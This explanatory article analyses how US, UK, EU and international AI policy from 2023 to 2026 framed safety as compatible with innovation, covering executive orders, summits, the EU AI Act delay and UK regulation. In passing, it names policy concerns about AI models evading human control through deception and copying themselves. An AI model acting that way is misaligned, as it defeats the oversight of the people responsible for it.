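# Innovation-compatible AI safety framings in government, 2023 to 2026

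## What a safety framing is and when a government has adopted one

A safety framing is a choice of words that presents a policy on artificial intelligence (AI) as an answer to one problem rather than another. Between 2023 and 2026, officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and California, and at international AI summits, had to explain why they wanted AI companies to test powerful models, publish information about them or let the state examine them. Very often they said that safety measures help innovation, or at least don't hinder it. Official language of this kind is an innovation-compatible safety framing. The main versions were the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", the label "pro-innovation", the motto "trust but verify" and the word "security".

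A phrase in a strategy paper commits a government to little, so showing that the government has adopted a framing takes more evidence than the phrase's publication.

The wording still matters because agencies work within their remits. Staff at an office for AI *safety* can study a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, even though nobody intended any harm, but staff at an office for AI *security* would have to persuade their minister that this falls within their remit. The wording also affects which duties seem reasonable. An official who worries about accidents will want to see test results, while one who worries about foreign spies will want better server security. *Does discourse matter?* (Feindt and Oels, 2005) makes the same point about the environment, arguing that how people describe a problem shapes whether and how governments deal with it. Its examples include governments that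 handle climate change as a security issue and environmental policy as a matter of competitiveness, which is close to what happened later with AI.

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the usual definition in *Framing* (1993). To frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Framing can involve defining a problem, naming its cause, making a moral judgment and recommending a remedy, though a text need not do all four. For example, a minister might describe a faulty AI model as "a threat to public trust". The minister would be defining the problem as lost trust and implying that the remedy is to restore confidence, while leaving out the people who relied on the model. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a frame includes.

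His main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told subjects that a disease would kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so both would save 200 people on average. Seventy-two percent of subjects chose the certain programme, but only 22 percent chose it when the psychologists described it as one in which 400 people would die.

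This does not carry straight over to governments. Ministry staff can recognize when two descriptions give the same numbers, and Entman warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee any influence on its audience. A framing is also not necessarily a trick. *Discourse, framing and narrative* (van Hulst, Metze and colleagues, 2024) notes that most framing happens subconsciously, although people can also use it as a strategy. Its example is Arctic oil drilling, which people can see as an environmental problem, an opportunity for the region or an answer to global energy demand. Each view leads to a different policy, and someone may sincerely hold any of them.

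### Three claims about innovation

An official who calls safety compatible with innovation may be making any of three claims. The enabling claim is that safety measures increase AI adoption or investment, usually by raising trust. The light-burden claim is that a measure requires too little of developers to slow them down. The balance claim is that safety and innovation conflict at the margin, and the policy trades them off well.

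An invented law helps to separate them. It obliges developers of frontier models to publish the results of their evaluations before release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. (Real laws draw the line around frontier models by the computing power that went into training, which is easier to count, or by tested ability, which is closer to the point and harder to establish.)

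Suppose the law delays every release by three months, which developers hate. But hospitals and banks that had refused to buy AI read the published results and start buying, so total adoption and investment rise. The enabling claim is then true and the light-burden claim is false. The balance claim is also false, since stricter publication increases innovation and there is no sacrifice to justify.

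If publication takes one employee a week and nobody reads the results, only the light-burden claim holds. The law requires little work, but it attracts no buyers and involves no trade-off.

In a third version, the three-month delay returns, no new buyers appear, and a few small firms give up, but the published results expose a fault that would have caused far more harm than the lost output. Of the three claims, only the balance claim is true here.

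Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. The enabling claim calls for adoption or investment figures from places with and without the law. Surveys of trust are weaker evidence, because people who report more trust don't always buy anything. The light-burden claim needs data on hours, fees and delays, ideally for both small and large developers. The balance claim is the hardest to support, because it needs estimates of the innovation lost and the harm avoided, and a judgment about how much innovation is worth giving up to avoid that harm.

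Versions of the enabling claim are easy to find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that misuse, malfunctions and systemic disruption can erode trust and impede adoption. This is plausible, but it concerns the effect of harm on adoption and does not show that any particular safety measure increases adoption. The report also states that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week while most risk management was still voluntary, which gives some reason to doubt the enabling claim. Hospitals and banks may be more cautious than individual chatbot users, and a comparison between sectors would help to settle whether they are.

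The balance claim has a worse problem with data, because Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic evidence on how common and severe the harms are for most AI risks. Any estimate of the harms to be balanced is therefore mostly guesswork. They describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

Officials can also avoid all three claims. They can replace the word "safety" with another, such as "security". The office, the staff and the tests may stay the same, but the risks that justify them change. Or they can reject safety talk as harmful in itself, on the view that warnings frighten investors and invite regulation even before any duty exists. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) quotes a statement in this spirit, that nobody will win the AI future by "hand-wringing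 about safety". The light-burden claim does not answer this objection, because the objection is to the warnings, however little work the rules require.

### Safety and security

In AI policy, "safety" usually covers accidents, misuse and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. "Security" covers deliberate attacks and, more broadly, threats to the state.

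In *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), the computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff distinguish the two by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Their analogy is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect random errors. But an attacker can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against attacks requires a code that depends on a secret key. The goal in both cases is an intact message, but the tools and expertise needed are different.

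A system can be secure but not safe, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues mention a medical AI that resists data theft but harms patients because of a built-in bias, and a self-driving car that is safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking. The two properties also overlap, since a hijacked car that crashes is both a security breach and a safety failure.

The definitions conflict over misuse, such as when a criminal tricks a model into writing malicious code. Lin and colleagues count this as a security matter because the exploitation is deliberate. It is a safety matter under the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, which defines safety as a system being unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". They reserve security for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

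The meaning of "security" has been broadening as well. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes under security the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), tests of whether models make cyberattacks easier, and techniques to contain potentially malicious AI agents. Containing such agents is very close to the problem of loss of control. Some writers extend the term further to cover AI's whole role in national security strategy. The contrast between "safety" and "security" is hard to express in Chinese because computer scientists have long translated both words as *anquan*, according to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026).

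A change of wording from "safety" to "security" doesn't by itself show which risks a government has dropped. Either word can cover misuse, and "security" can, with some effort, cover loss of control too. Accidents with no attacker, such as harm from a biased medical system, fit worst under "security", so they are the first risk to look for in an agency's remit after its name changes.

### Five tests of adoption

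In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, the political scientist Peter Hall (1993) studied how British economic policy moved from Keynesian ideas, which focused on employment, to monetarist ones, which focused on inflation. He found that policymakers' assumptions are embedded in their terminology, which is a good reason to track it. But he also argued that a contest between such sets of ideas ends only when supporters of the new one gain authority over policy and change the organisation and its standard procedures. In 1976 a Labour prime minister told his party that Britain could no longer spend its way out of recession, but the sharpest break in policy came under a different government, after the 1979 election.

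*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a similar process between countries, a life cycle in which norms emerge, spread in a cascade, and finally become internalised.

This work suggests five tests of adoption: official wording, repetition by other governments, an institution, a duty or power, and survival of a change of government. An institution means a body with staff and a remit that match the framing. A duty or power exists when a developer must do something or an official may compel or block something.

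In the United States, survival depends partly on the legal instrument. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it without one. A president can't revoke a state law this way, but federal law can override it, which is called preemption. A duty can then disappear even if the state still supports it. Where the government has not yet changed, survival is unknown.

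Here are the tests applied to an invented technology ministry with the slogan "Safe AI grows faster".

| Test | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official wording | The minister put the slogan in the national AI strategy | Pass |
| Repetition by other governments | Two neighbouring countries signed a joint statement that included it | Pass |
| An institution | The ministry opened an AI safety office with nine staff | Pass, barely |
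| A duty or power | Developers send the office their test results if they feel like it | Fail |
| Survival of a change of government | A new minister kept the office and dropped the slogan | Mixed |

Adding up the tests the ministry passed would overstate how far it has adopted the framing, because they were easier than the one it failed. The slogan and the joint statement probably took a few days to draft, while a duty would have meant a fight with developers. A second country fails the test on wording because its ministers never mention safety, but it does more to change what developers do because its officials may refuse to buy any model without published evaluations.

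Wording alone is also weak evidence because people who disagree can sign the same sentence. "Safe AI grows faster" sounds like the enabling claim, but a signatory who cares only about growth can read it as a promise not to impose anything expensive. Governments can also abandon commitments, even those with numerical targets, which are easier to check than a slogan. Hall describes how Margaret Thatcher's government wrote targets for the growth of the money supply into its official strategy in 1980 and had all but abandoned strict targets by 1985, with no change of government in between.

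### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The dates for the UK institute come from *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, and the months of the summits come from Bengio and colleagues. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) and *Position* (2026) cover much of the same sequence of events.

- 29 March 2023: The UK government publishes its white paper on a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.
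- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and announces the AI Safety Institute (AISI).
- 21–22 May 2024: At the AI Seoul Summit, 16 AI companies make safety commitments.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047.
- 23 January 2025: President Donald Trump signs an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
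- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance speaks.
- 14 February 2025: The UK government renames AISI the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in Delhi.
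- June 2026: Trump signs an executive order on AI innovation and security; House members propose a three-year preemption of state AI laws, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

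## The "safe, secure and trustworthy" phrase of the 2023 US executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Within five months the G7 and the United Nations General Assembly had used the same three adjectives in official texts. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. All three words were already in use before 2023, and "trustworthy" had a somewhat broader meaning in the documents that made it popular.

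### "Trustworthy" in 2019 and 2020

In April 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which define a trustworthy system as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Safety and security both fall under the robustness requirement, so the guidelines treat them as parts of trustworthiness.

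The group also expected objections about innovation. In the European Commission's December 2018 *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, it said it did not intend to stifle innovation and presented ethics as a way to win users' trust.

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles that were also built on the word "trustworthy". Its 36 members and six other countries signed up, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), last revised in 2024, makes an economic argument, describing trustworthiness as "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". Governments also hoped to turn it into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This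 adds to the enabling claim by implying that the makers of more trustworthy AI will outsell their rivals.

The United States adopted the word "trustworthy" under Trump. In December 2020 he signed an order on how federal agencies use AI, with "trustworthy" in the title and "Safe, secure, and resilient" as one of nine principles. The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) states the enabling claim unusually plainly: "The ongoing adoption and acceptance of AI will depend significantly on public trust." Agencies had to list their uses of AI, then fix or retire any system that broke the principles. The order exempted defence and intelligence and put no duties on private developers.

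Within that scope the claim is fairly plausible, because a scandal over one agency's system could make other agencies hesitate to buy. But neither the OECD nor Trump supported it with adoption figures.

### The company commitments of July 2023

Biden's White House first used the full phrase three months before the order. On 21 July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed in ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments under three headings:

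- **Safety:** test models before release, including with outside experts, and share information about risks with governments and other companies.
- **Security:** protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
- **Trust:** help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what models can and can't do, study bias and privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

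This is probably the closest the Biden administration came to defining the phrase. Trust, previously the umbrella term, had become a third category for commitments that involved neither testing nor protection. One of these commitments fits the category oddly, because a company could honour it by training a model to detect cancer early, whether or not anybody trusted the result.

The safety heading covered a lot of deliberate misuse. Testers were to examine whether a model made it easier to build biological or chemical weapons or to attack computer systems. They were also to test for bias and for a model's ability to copy itself. Lin and colleagues, who distinguish safety from security by intent, would classify much of this as security.

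The companies also endorsed a version of the enabling claim, agreeing that robust red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is "essential for building successful products, ensuring public confidence in AI". This is some evidence that they did not see testing only as a burden. The evidence is weaker because the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies decided for themselves how much testing was enough.

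The White House called the voluntary commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws and enforcement would have to follow. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the same view in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the accompanying White House fact sheet, parts of which appear in PYMNTS's *White House*, officials said they wanted to ensure that innovation did not come at the expense of Americans' rights and safety, which suggests that they thought it could.

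### The argument of the order

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has 33 lettered definitions, including ones for "omics" and "self-healing network", but none for "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". Readers have to infer what those three words mean from context.

The first of the order's eight guiding principles is that AI must be "safe and secure", meaning that a system works as intended, withstands misuse and dangerous modification, and complies with federal law. The order lists biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. It includes loss of control in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by evading human control through deception.

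The order's title includes "trustworthy", but its two opening sections, on purpose and policy, don't use the word. The closest they come is in the principle on civil rights, where Biden wanted to hold developers and users of AI to standards against discrimination because only then could Americans "trust AI to advance civil rights". The word reappears in the instructions to the government's standards agency, as part of the set phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

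The argument of the opening sections goes roughly like this:

1. AI can make the world more prosperous, productive, innovative and secure.
2. Irresponsible use can worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security.
3. "Harnessing AI for good and realizing its myriad benefits requires mitigating its substantial risks."
4. Capabilities are advancing so quickly that the United States has to lead now.
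5. Leading means pioneering safeguards and promoting them abroad, as well as building the technology.
6. Testing, monitoring and content labels provide a foundation for addressing the risks "without unduly reducing its benefits".
7. So the federal government should govern AI under the eight principles.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, where "requires" could mean two things, and Biden's text supports either reading. It could mean that people will not use AI until someone has dealt with the risks. This is a strong form of the enabling claim, and the popularity of chatbots is evidence against it. It could also mean that harms subtract from benefits, so a country that prevents harm ends up with more benefit overall. This is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether prevention speeds up or slows down innovation.

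Premise 6 is about balancing safeguards against AI's benefits. By using the word "unduly", the White House conceded that safeguards would reduce some of those benefits and promised only that the reduction would be reasonable. It gave no measure of what would be reasonable, so nobody could check whether it had kept the promise.

These sections do not claim that safety rules impose only a light burden. The principle on innovation mostly covers other topics, such as training, immigration of skilled workers and intellectual property. It also calls for protecting small developers from dominant firms that control chips, computing power and data. It does not list safety rules among the threats to innovation, and it includes little that addresses the view that they are one.

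### The duties beneath the words

The order assigns dozens of tasks, most of them to federal agencies. The table lists the tasks in the safety and security section that affected, or might have affected, people outside government.

| Who | What the order provided for | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers of the largest models | Reports to the government on training plans, protection of model weights and test results | Binding |
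| Owners of very large computing clusters | Reports on their location and total computing power | Binding |
| US cloud providers | Reports on foreign customers who train powerful models, and identity checks through foreign resellers | Binding once the Commerce Department issued rules |
| Operators of critical infrastructure | Guidelines on AI risk, with steps towards making them compulsory | Voluntary at first |
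| Life-science researchers with federal money | Purchase of synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework | Condition of funding |

Until the Commerce Department chose a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The duty also covered computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second.

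A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs use perhaps 40 percent of that maximum, so a month is more realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in October 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the model threshold, so the duty was for the next generation of models.

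Developers had to describe the physical and digital security around training, say who held the model weights, and report the results of red-team tests. Until official testing guidance existed, the last requirement covered any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. They did not need approval to train or release a model. The interim rule also did not clearly require them to run the tests, so a company that had run none would have had little to report about testing.

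Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so Biden relied on existing laws. For the reports he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The stated aim of the reporting section is to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which sounds more like supply policy than accident prevention, presumably because the Act is about supply. For the cloud rules he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions. The binding duties on AI companies therefore rested on national security powers, even though "safe" came first in the order's title.

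The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, got most of the technical work. It had 270 days to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems. These included a supplement on generative AI to its existing risk management framework, another on secure software development, and procedures for red-teaming. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help provide test environments. Companies did not have to follow this guidance, although the reporting duty would have required them to disclose how their models did in tests based on it. The Commerce Department set up the US AISI inside NIST to do much of this work.

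### Whether it hindered innovation

Republicans promised in their 2024 party platform to repeal the order, which they said "hinders AI Innovation". The order's main reporting duty offers little support for that claim. Reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard training chip of the time, depending on the numerical precision. That hardware costs well over a billion dollars. A company that can afford it can also afford a few people to write the reports, and it could continue training while they did.

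The critics have a stronger case on biology and cloud providers. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of capacity would pass the threshold of 10^23 operations in about three days, which is within reach of a university consortium or a start-up with a decent grant. Checking the identity of foreign customers who buy cloud services through resellers also creates work for firms that train no models themselves. The White House seems to have anticipated this, because it told the Commerce Department to avoid "an undue burden" on the resellers.

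The third cost is uncertainty about future regulation. Biden's order called for "rigorous regulation" against discrimination, asked for recommendations on regulating models that might help to create weapons, and started a process to make infrastructure guidelines mandatory. An investor in 2023 could reasonably have expected more rules, even if the existing ones cost little to follow. This cost is real but hard to measure, and most of those rules were never adopted.

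Defenders of the order could reply that the seven leading companies had already promised most of what it asked for, including testing their models, guarding the weights and publishing results. A duty to send similar material to the government adds little to those promises, and it stops a less careful rival from saving money by skipping the work. I find this persuasive for those seven companies, but much less so for a biology start-up that had promised nothing.

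The reply is also weak because the reports were for officials. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system would never have read them, so they could hardly have raised its trust. The measures that might have reached buyers and the public, such as NIST's guidelines and content labels, were voluntary for companies. The reporting requirement was the order's strongest duty on developers, but it was also the one least connected to the enabling claim.

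### The G7 and the United Nations

In July 2023 the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". On the day Biden signed his order, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, along with eleven guiding principles. Both came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started that year as the group's chair, and both had the stated aim of promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide".

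Most of the July commitments reappear in the code, including testing models before release, reporting publicly on their capabilities and limits, protecting against theft, labeling content and using AI to address the world's great challenges. The code adds items on technical standards, personal data and intellectual property. Officials negotiated the American and G7 texts over the same months, so it is hard to say who borrowed the phrase from whom. The code is voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which companies describe how they follow it, so outsiders can compare their accounts.

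The United States then took the phrase to the UN. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-led resolution called "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". More than 120 countries co-sponsored it.

The Assembly resolved to promote such systems to speed up progress on the UN's development goals and to narrow the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries. It encouraged governments to develop rules and other oversight. In its firmest language, it called on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, and this one covers only non-military AI.

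The phrase's meaning changed again in the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which was largely about development and access and excluded military uses, where many of the security risks lie. The executive order had used the phrase to introduce reports on weapons risks and stolen model weights. The resolution's different scope probably helps explain how so many governments could agree to it. Summit declarations also used versions of the phrase, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California used it in 2025.

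### The revocation and what outlasted it

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Apart from the title of the revoked order, the new order never uses the words "safe", "trustworthy" or "risk". It describes earlier policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" without naming any burden or giving a cost.

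The new order did not cancel everything agencies had done under the old one. It required three senior advisers to review those actions and identify any that stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime.

The reporting duty had the least protection. In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to obtain reports, and in September the department proposed a rule to collect them every quarter. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office, so the duty still depended on the order.

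The revocation affected softer measures less. Anyone could still use the supplement on generative AI that NIST had published in July 2024, and the US AISI continued until it was renamed in June 2025. The companies' July 2023 commitments last, by their terms, until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, so the revocation did not end them, although no agency enforces them.

Trump's 2020 order had stronger legal support than Biden's. Congress had passed a law requiring the president's budget office to consider the order's principles when it writes guidance on federal AI use, according to a copy of the law on CustomsMobile. In 2025 the White House told the same office to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacement for the main memo, issued in April 2025, has "Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust" in its title. So the enabling claim survived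 for the government's own use of AI, where Trump had first made it, while the duties on private developers disappeared.

### The European Union's delay

The EU attached far heavier duties to "trustworthy" than the United States did. The first article of its AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all member states, lists among its purposes promoting the "uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. The word "uptake" implies that trustworthiness helps adoption. EU governments' decision to postpone the duties meant to create that trust suggests they had reservations about this claim.

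EU lawmakers postponed some of the AI Act's duties anyway. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, where national governments sit, approved it later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before many of the duties it postponed would have begun.

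The delay applies to "high-risk" systems. Duties for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules for general-purpose models, the closest European equivalent to Biden's reporting duty, have applied since August 2025. Models are presumed to fall under the strictest tier of these rules if their training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

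One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following these official standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the first of the standards were published only that month and that the rest were still in development. Without standards, a company would have to guess what an adequate risk assessment looks like, and might have to pay for a second one if it guessed wrong. Someone could support postponing the duties for this reason and still believe that they will eventually build trust.

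The European Parliament also described the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. The omnibus simplifies paperwork for smaller firms, which implies that the original burden on them was not light. But it also shows that the EU had not simply given up on safety duties, because it adds bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

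Critics who find the Act too burdensome were not satisfied either. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). In her view, the EU had only gained time. She has a point about the high-risk duties, since most are still in the law and will apply to companies from December 2027 unless the EU moves the date again. If the standards are ready by then, missing standards will no longer explain another delay.

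## The UK's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation

The UK government called its approach to AI regulation "pro-innovation". It promised to add very few legal duties and left AI to existing regulators working under existing laws, while the EU was attaching legal duties to the word "trustworthy". The same UK government created an institute to test the most powerful models and hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Labour won power in July 2024 with a promise to legislate on those models. By early December 2026 it had introduced no dedicated bill, and a senior minister was arguing against one.

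### From "light-touch" to "proportionate"

The UK's approach predates the "pro-innovation" label. In 2018, ministers agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, 2023). In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the government aimed to build the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system of AI governance.

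A fuller version followed in July 2022, in the UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. Nadine Dorries, then the digital secretary, wrote in the foreword that the rules should be "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking". Regulators should try guidance or voluntary measures before anything stronger, and focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". That focus would exclude the risks of frontier models that nobody has built yet, since those risks are hypothetical by definition.

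On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the UK government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). In her foreword, the new technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the framework "proportionate and pro-innovation" rather than "light-touch", and presented the freedom to choose it as a benefit of leaving the EU. The white paper defines "pro-innovation" as "enabling rather than stifling responsible innovation". The definition doesn't specify which innovation is responsible, so almost anyone could agree with it.

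### How the framework worked

The white paper sets out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning people can challenge a harmful decision and get it put right. Existing regulators would interpret the principles for their own sectors. A medicines regulator and a financial regulator could therefore ask for quite different things under the transparency principle.

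The white paper gives the example of a fictional insurer that wants to set premiums with AI. Data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law could all apply to it, and its staff may struggle to work out what each requires. Under the framework, the regulators would explain, ideally together, what fairness means for an insurance algorithm. The insurer would get clearer guidance, but the regulators would gain no new powers over it.

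Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator. A central team in government would instead monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators, and check whether the framework was working, including whether it supported innovation. It would also support sandboxes, in which a firm tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed.

| Who | What the 2023 framework asked of them | Force |
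| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that develop or use AI | Obey existing law on data, equality, consumers and product safety | Already binding |
| Existing regulators | Apply the five principles within their remits | At their discretion |
| Central government | Monitor risks, coordinate regulators and evaluate the framework | Policy commitment |

The government expected to add one legal duty "when parliamentary time allows". It would have required regulators, but not companies, to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have had to consider the principles but could still have decided that something else mattered more. Ministers reserved the right to drop the duty if the framework worked without it. The Conservatives lost the 2024 election without having introduced it.

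### The argument and its weak points

The case for the framework has roughly this form:

1. Rigid rules slow innovation and adoption.
2. If nobody manages the risks of AI, the public will lose trust in it.
3. People and organisations that don't trust AI are slow to adopt it.
4. Regulators who know their sectors can manage the risks with flexible principles.
5. So flexible principles are good for both safety and innovation.

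Premises 2 and 3 make up the enabling claim, and premises 1 and 4 together support a light-burden claim. The UK government also made the balance claim when it promised to weigh "real risks against the opportunities and benefits". The three claims can each be true of different rules, but a minister who holds all three can defend almost any amount of regulation, including none.

The white paper's own evidence complicates premise 1. Firms told officials that conflicting requirements from different regulators were a burden, and warned that incoherent regulation could drive smaller businesses out of the market. They also said that the lack of economy-wide AI rules created uncertainty that could stifle innovation. These complaints are about incoherence, which a clear statute might fix just as well as voluntary principles could. The white paper also cites product safety law as an example of regulation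 that increased innovation, by pushing companies towards safer products.

The better support for premise 1 is that AI changes quickly, so a detailed law can be out of date before it takes effect. Roberts and colleagues point out that large language models forced EU lawmakers to revise their draft AI Act, which they could do only because it was still a draft. The EU's later postponement of the Act's high-risk duties supports the same point. This argument counts heavily against a long statute full of technical requirements, but much less against a short one that requires, say, developers to report serious incidents.

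Premise 2 is plausible, but whether premise 3 holds depends on who is adopting AI. Donelan wrote that, without action, consumers, public services and businesses would be "nervous about adopting" AI. This is more plausible for hospitals than for consumers. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66 percent said they used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. Evidently, many people use AI that they don't much trust. They might use it more, or for more important things, if they trusted it, but the survey can't show whether they would.

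Critics concentrated on premise 4. Roberts and colleagues saw strengths in leaving AI to sector regulators, who can give more scrutiny to a system that helps doctors make high-risk decisions than to one that plans deliveries. Regulators can also update guidance without waiting for Parliament. Their example was the national guidance on how police in England and Wales may use live facial recognition. But how well guidance protects people depends on the law behind it, and the white paper gave regulators no new enforcement powers and few details about money or staff. Roberts and colleagues also thought central government's growing emphasis on "promoting innovation through weakening checks" would undermine the whole approach.

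The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued in July 2023 that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator to apply the principles or were only partly regulated. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at Bristol, thought the approach especially inadequate for the public sector's own use of AI. The link between trust and adoption is weakest there, because someone whose benefits office uses a faulty algorithm can't switch to another one.

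General-purpose models are the hardest case for premise 4. Suppose a hospital, a bank and an employer all build on the same faulty model. Three regulators can each deal with the organisation in their own sector, but none is clearly responsible for making the developer fix the model. The government admitted in the white paper that it was not yet clear how to divide responsibility along the supply chain. Three years later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described the same problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that powerful developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI.

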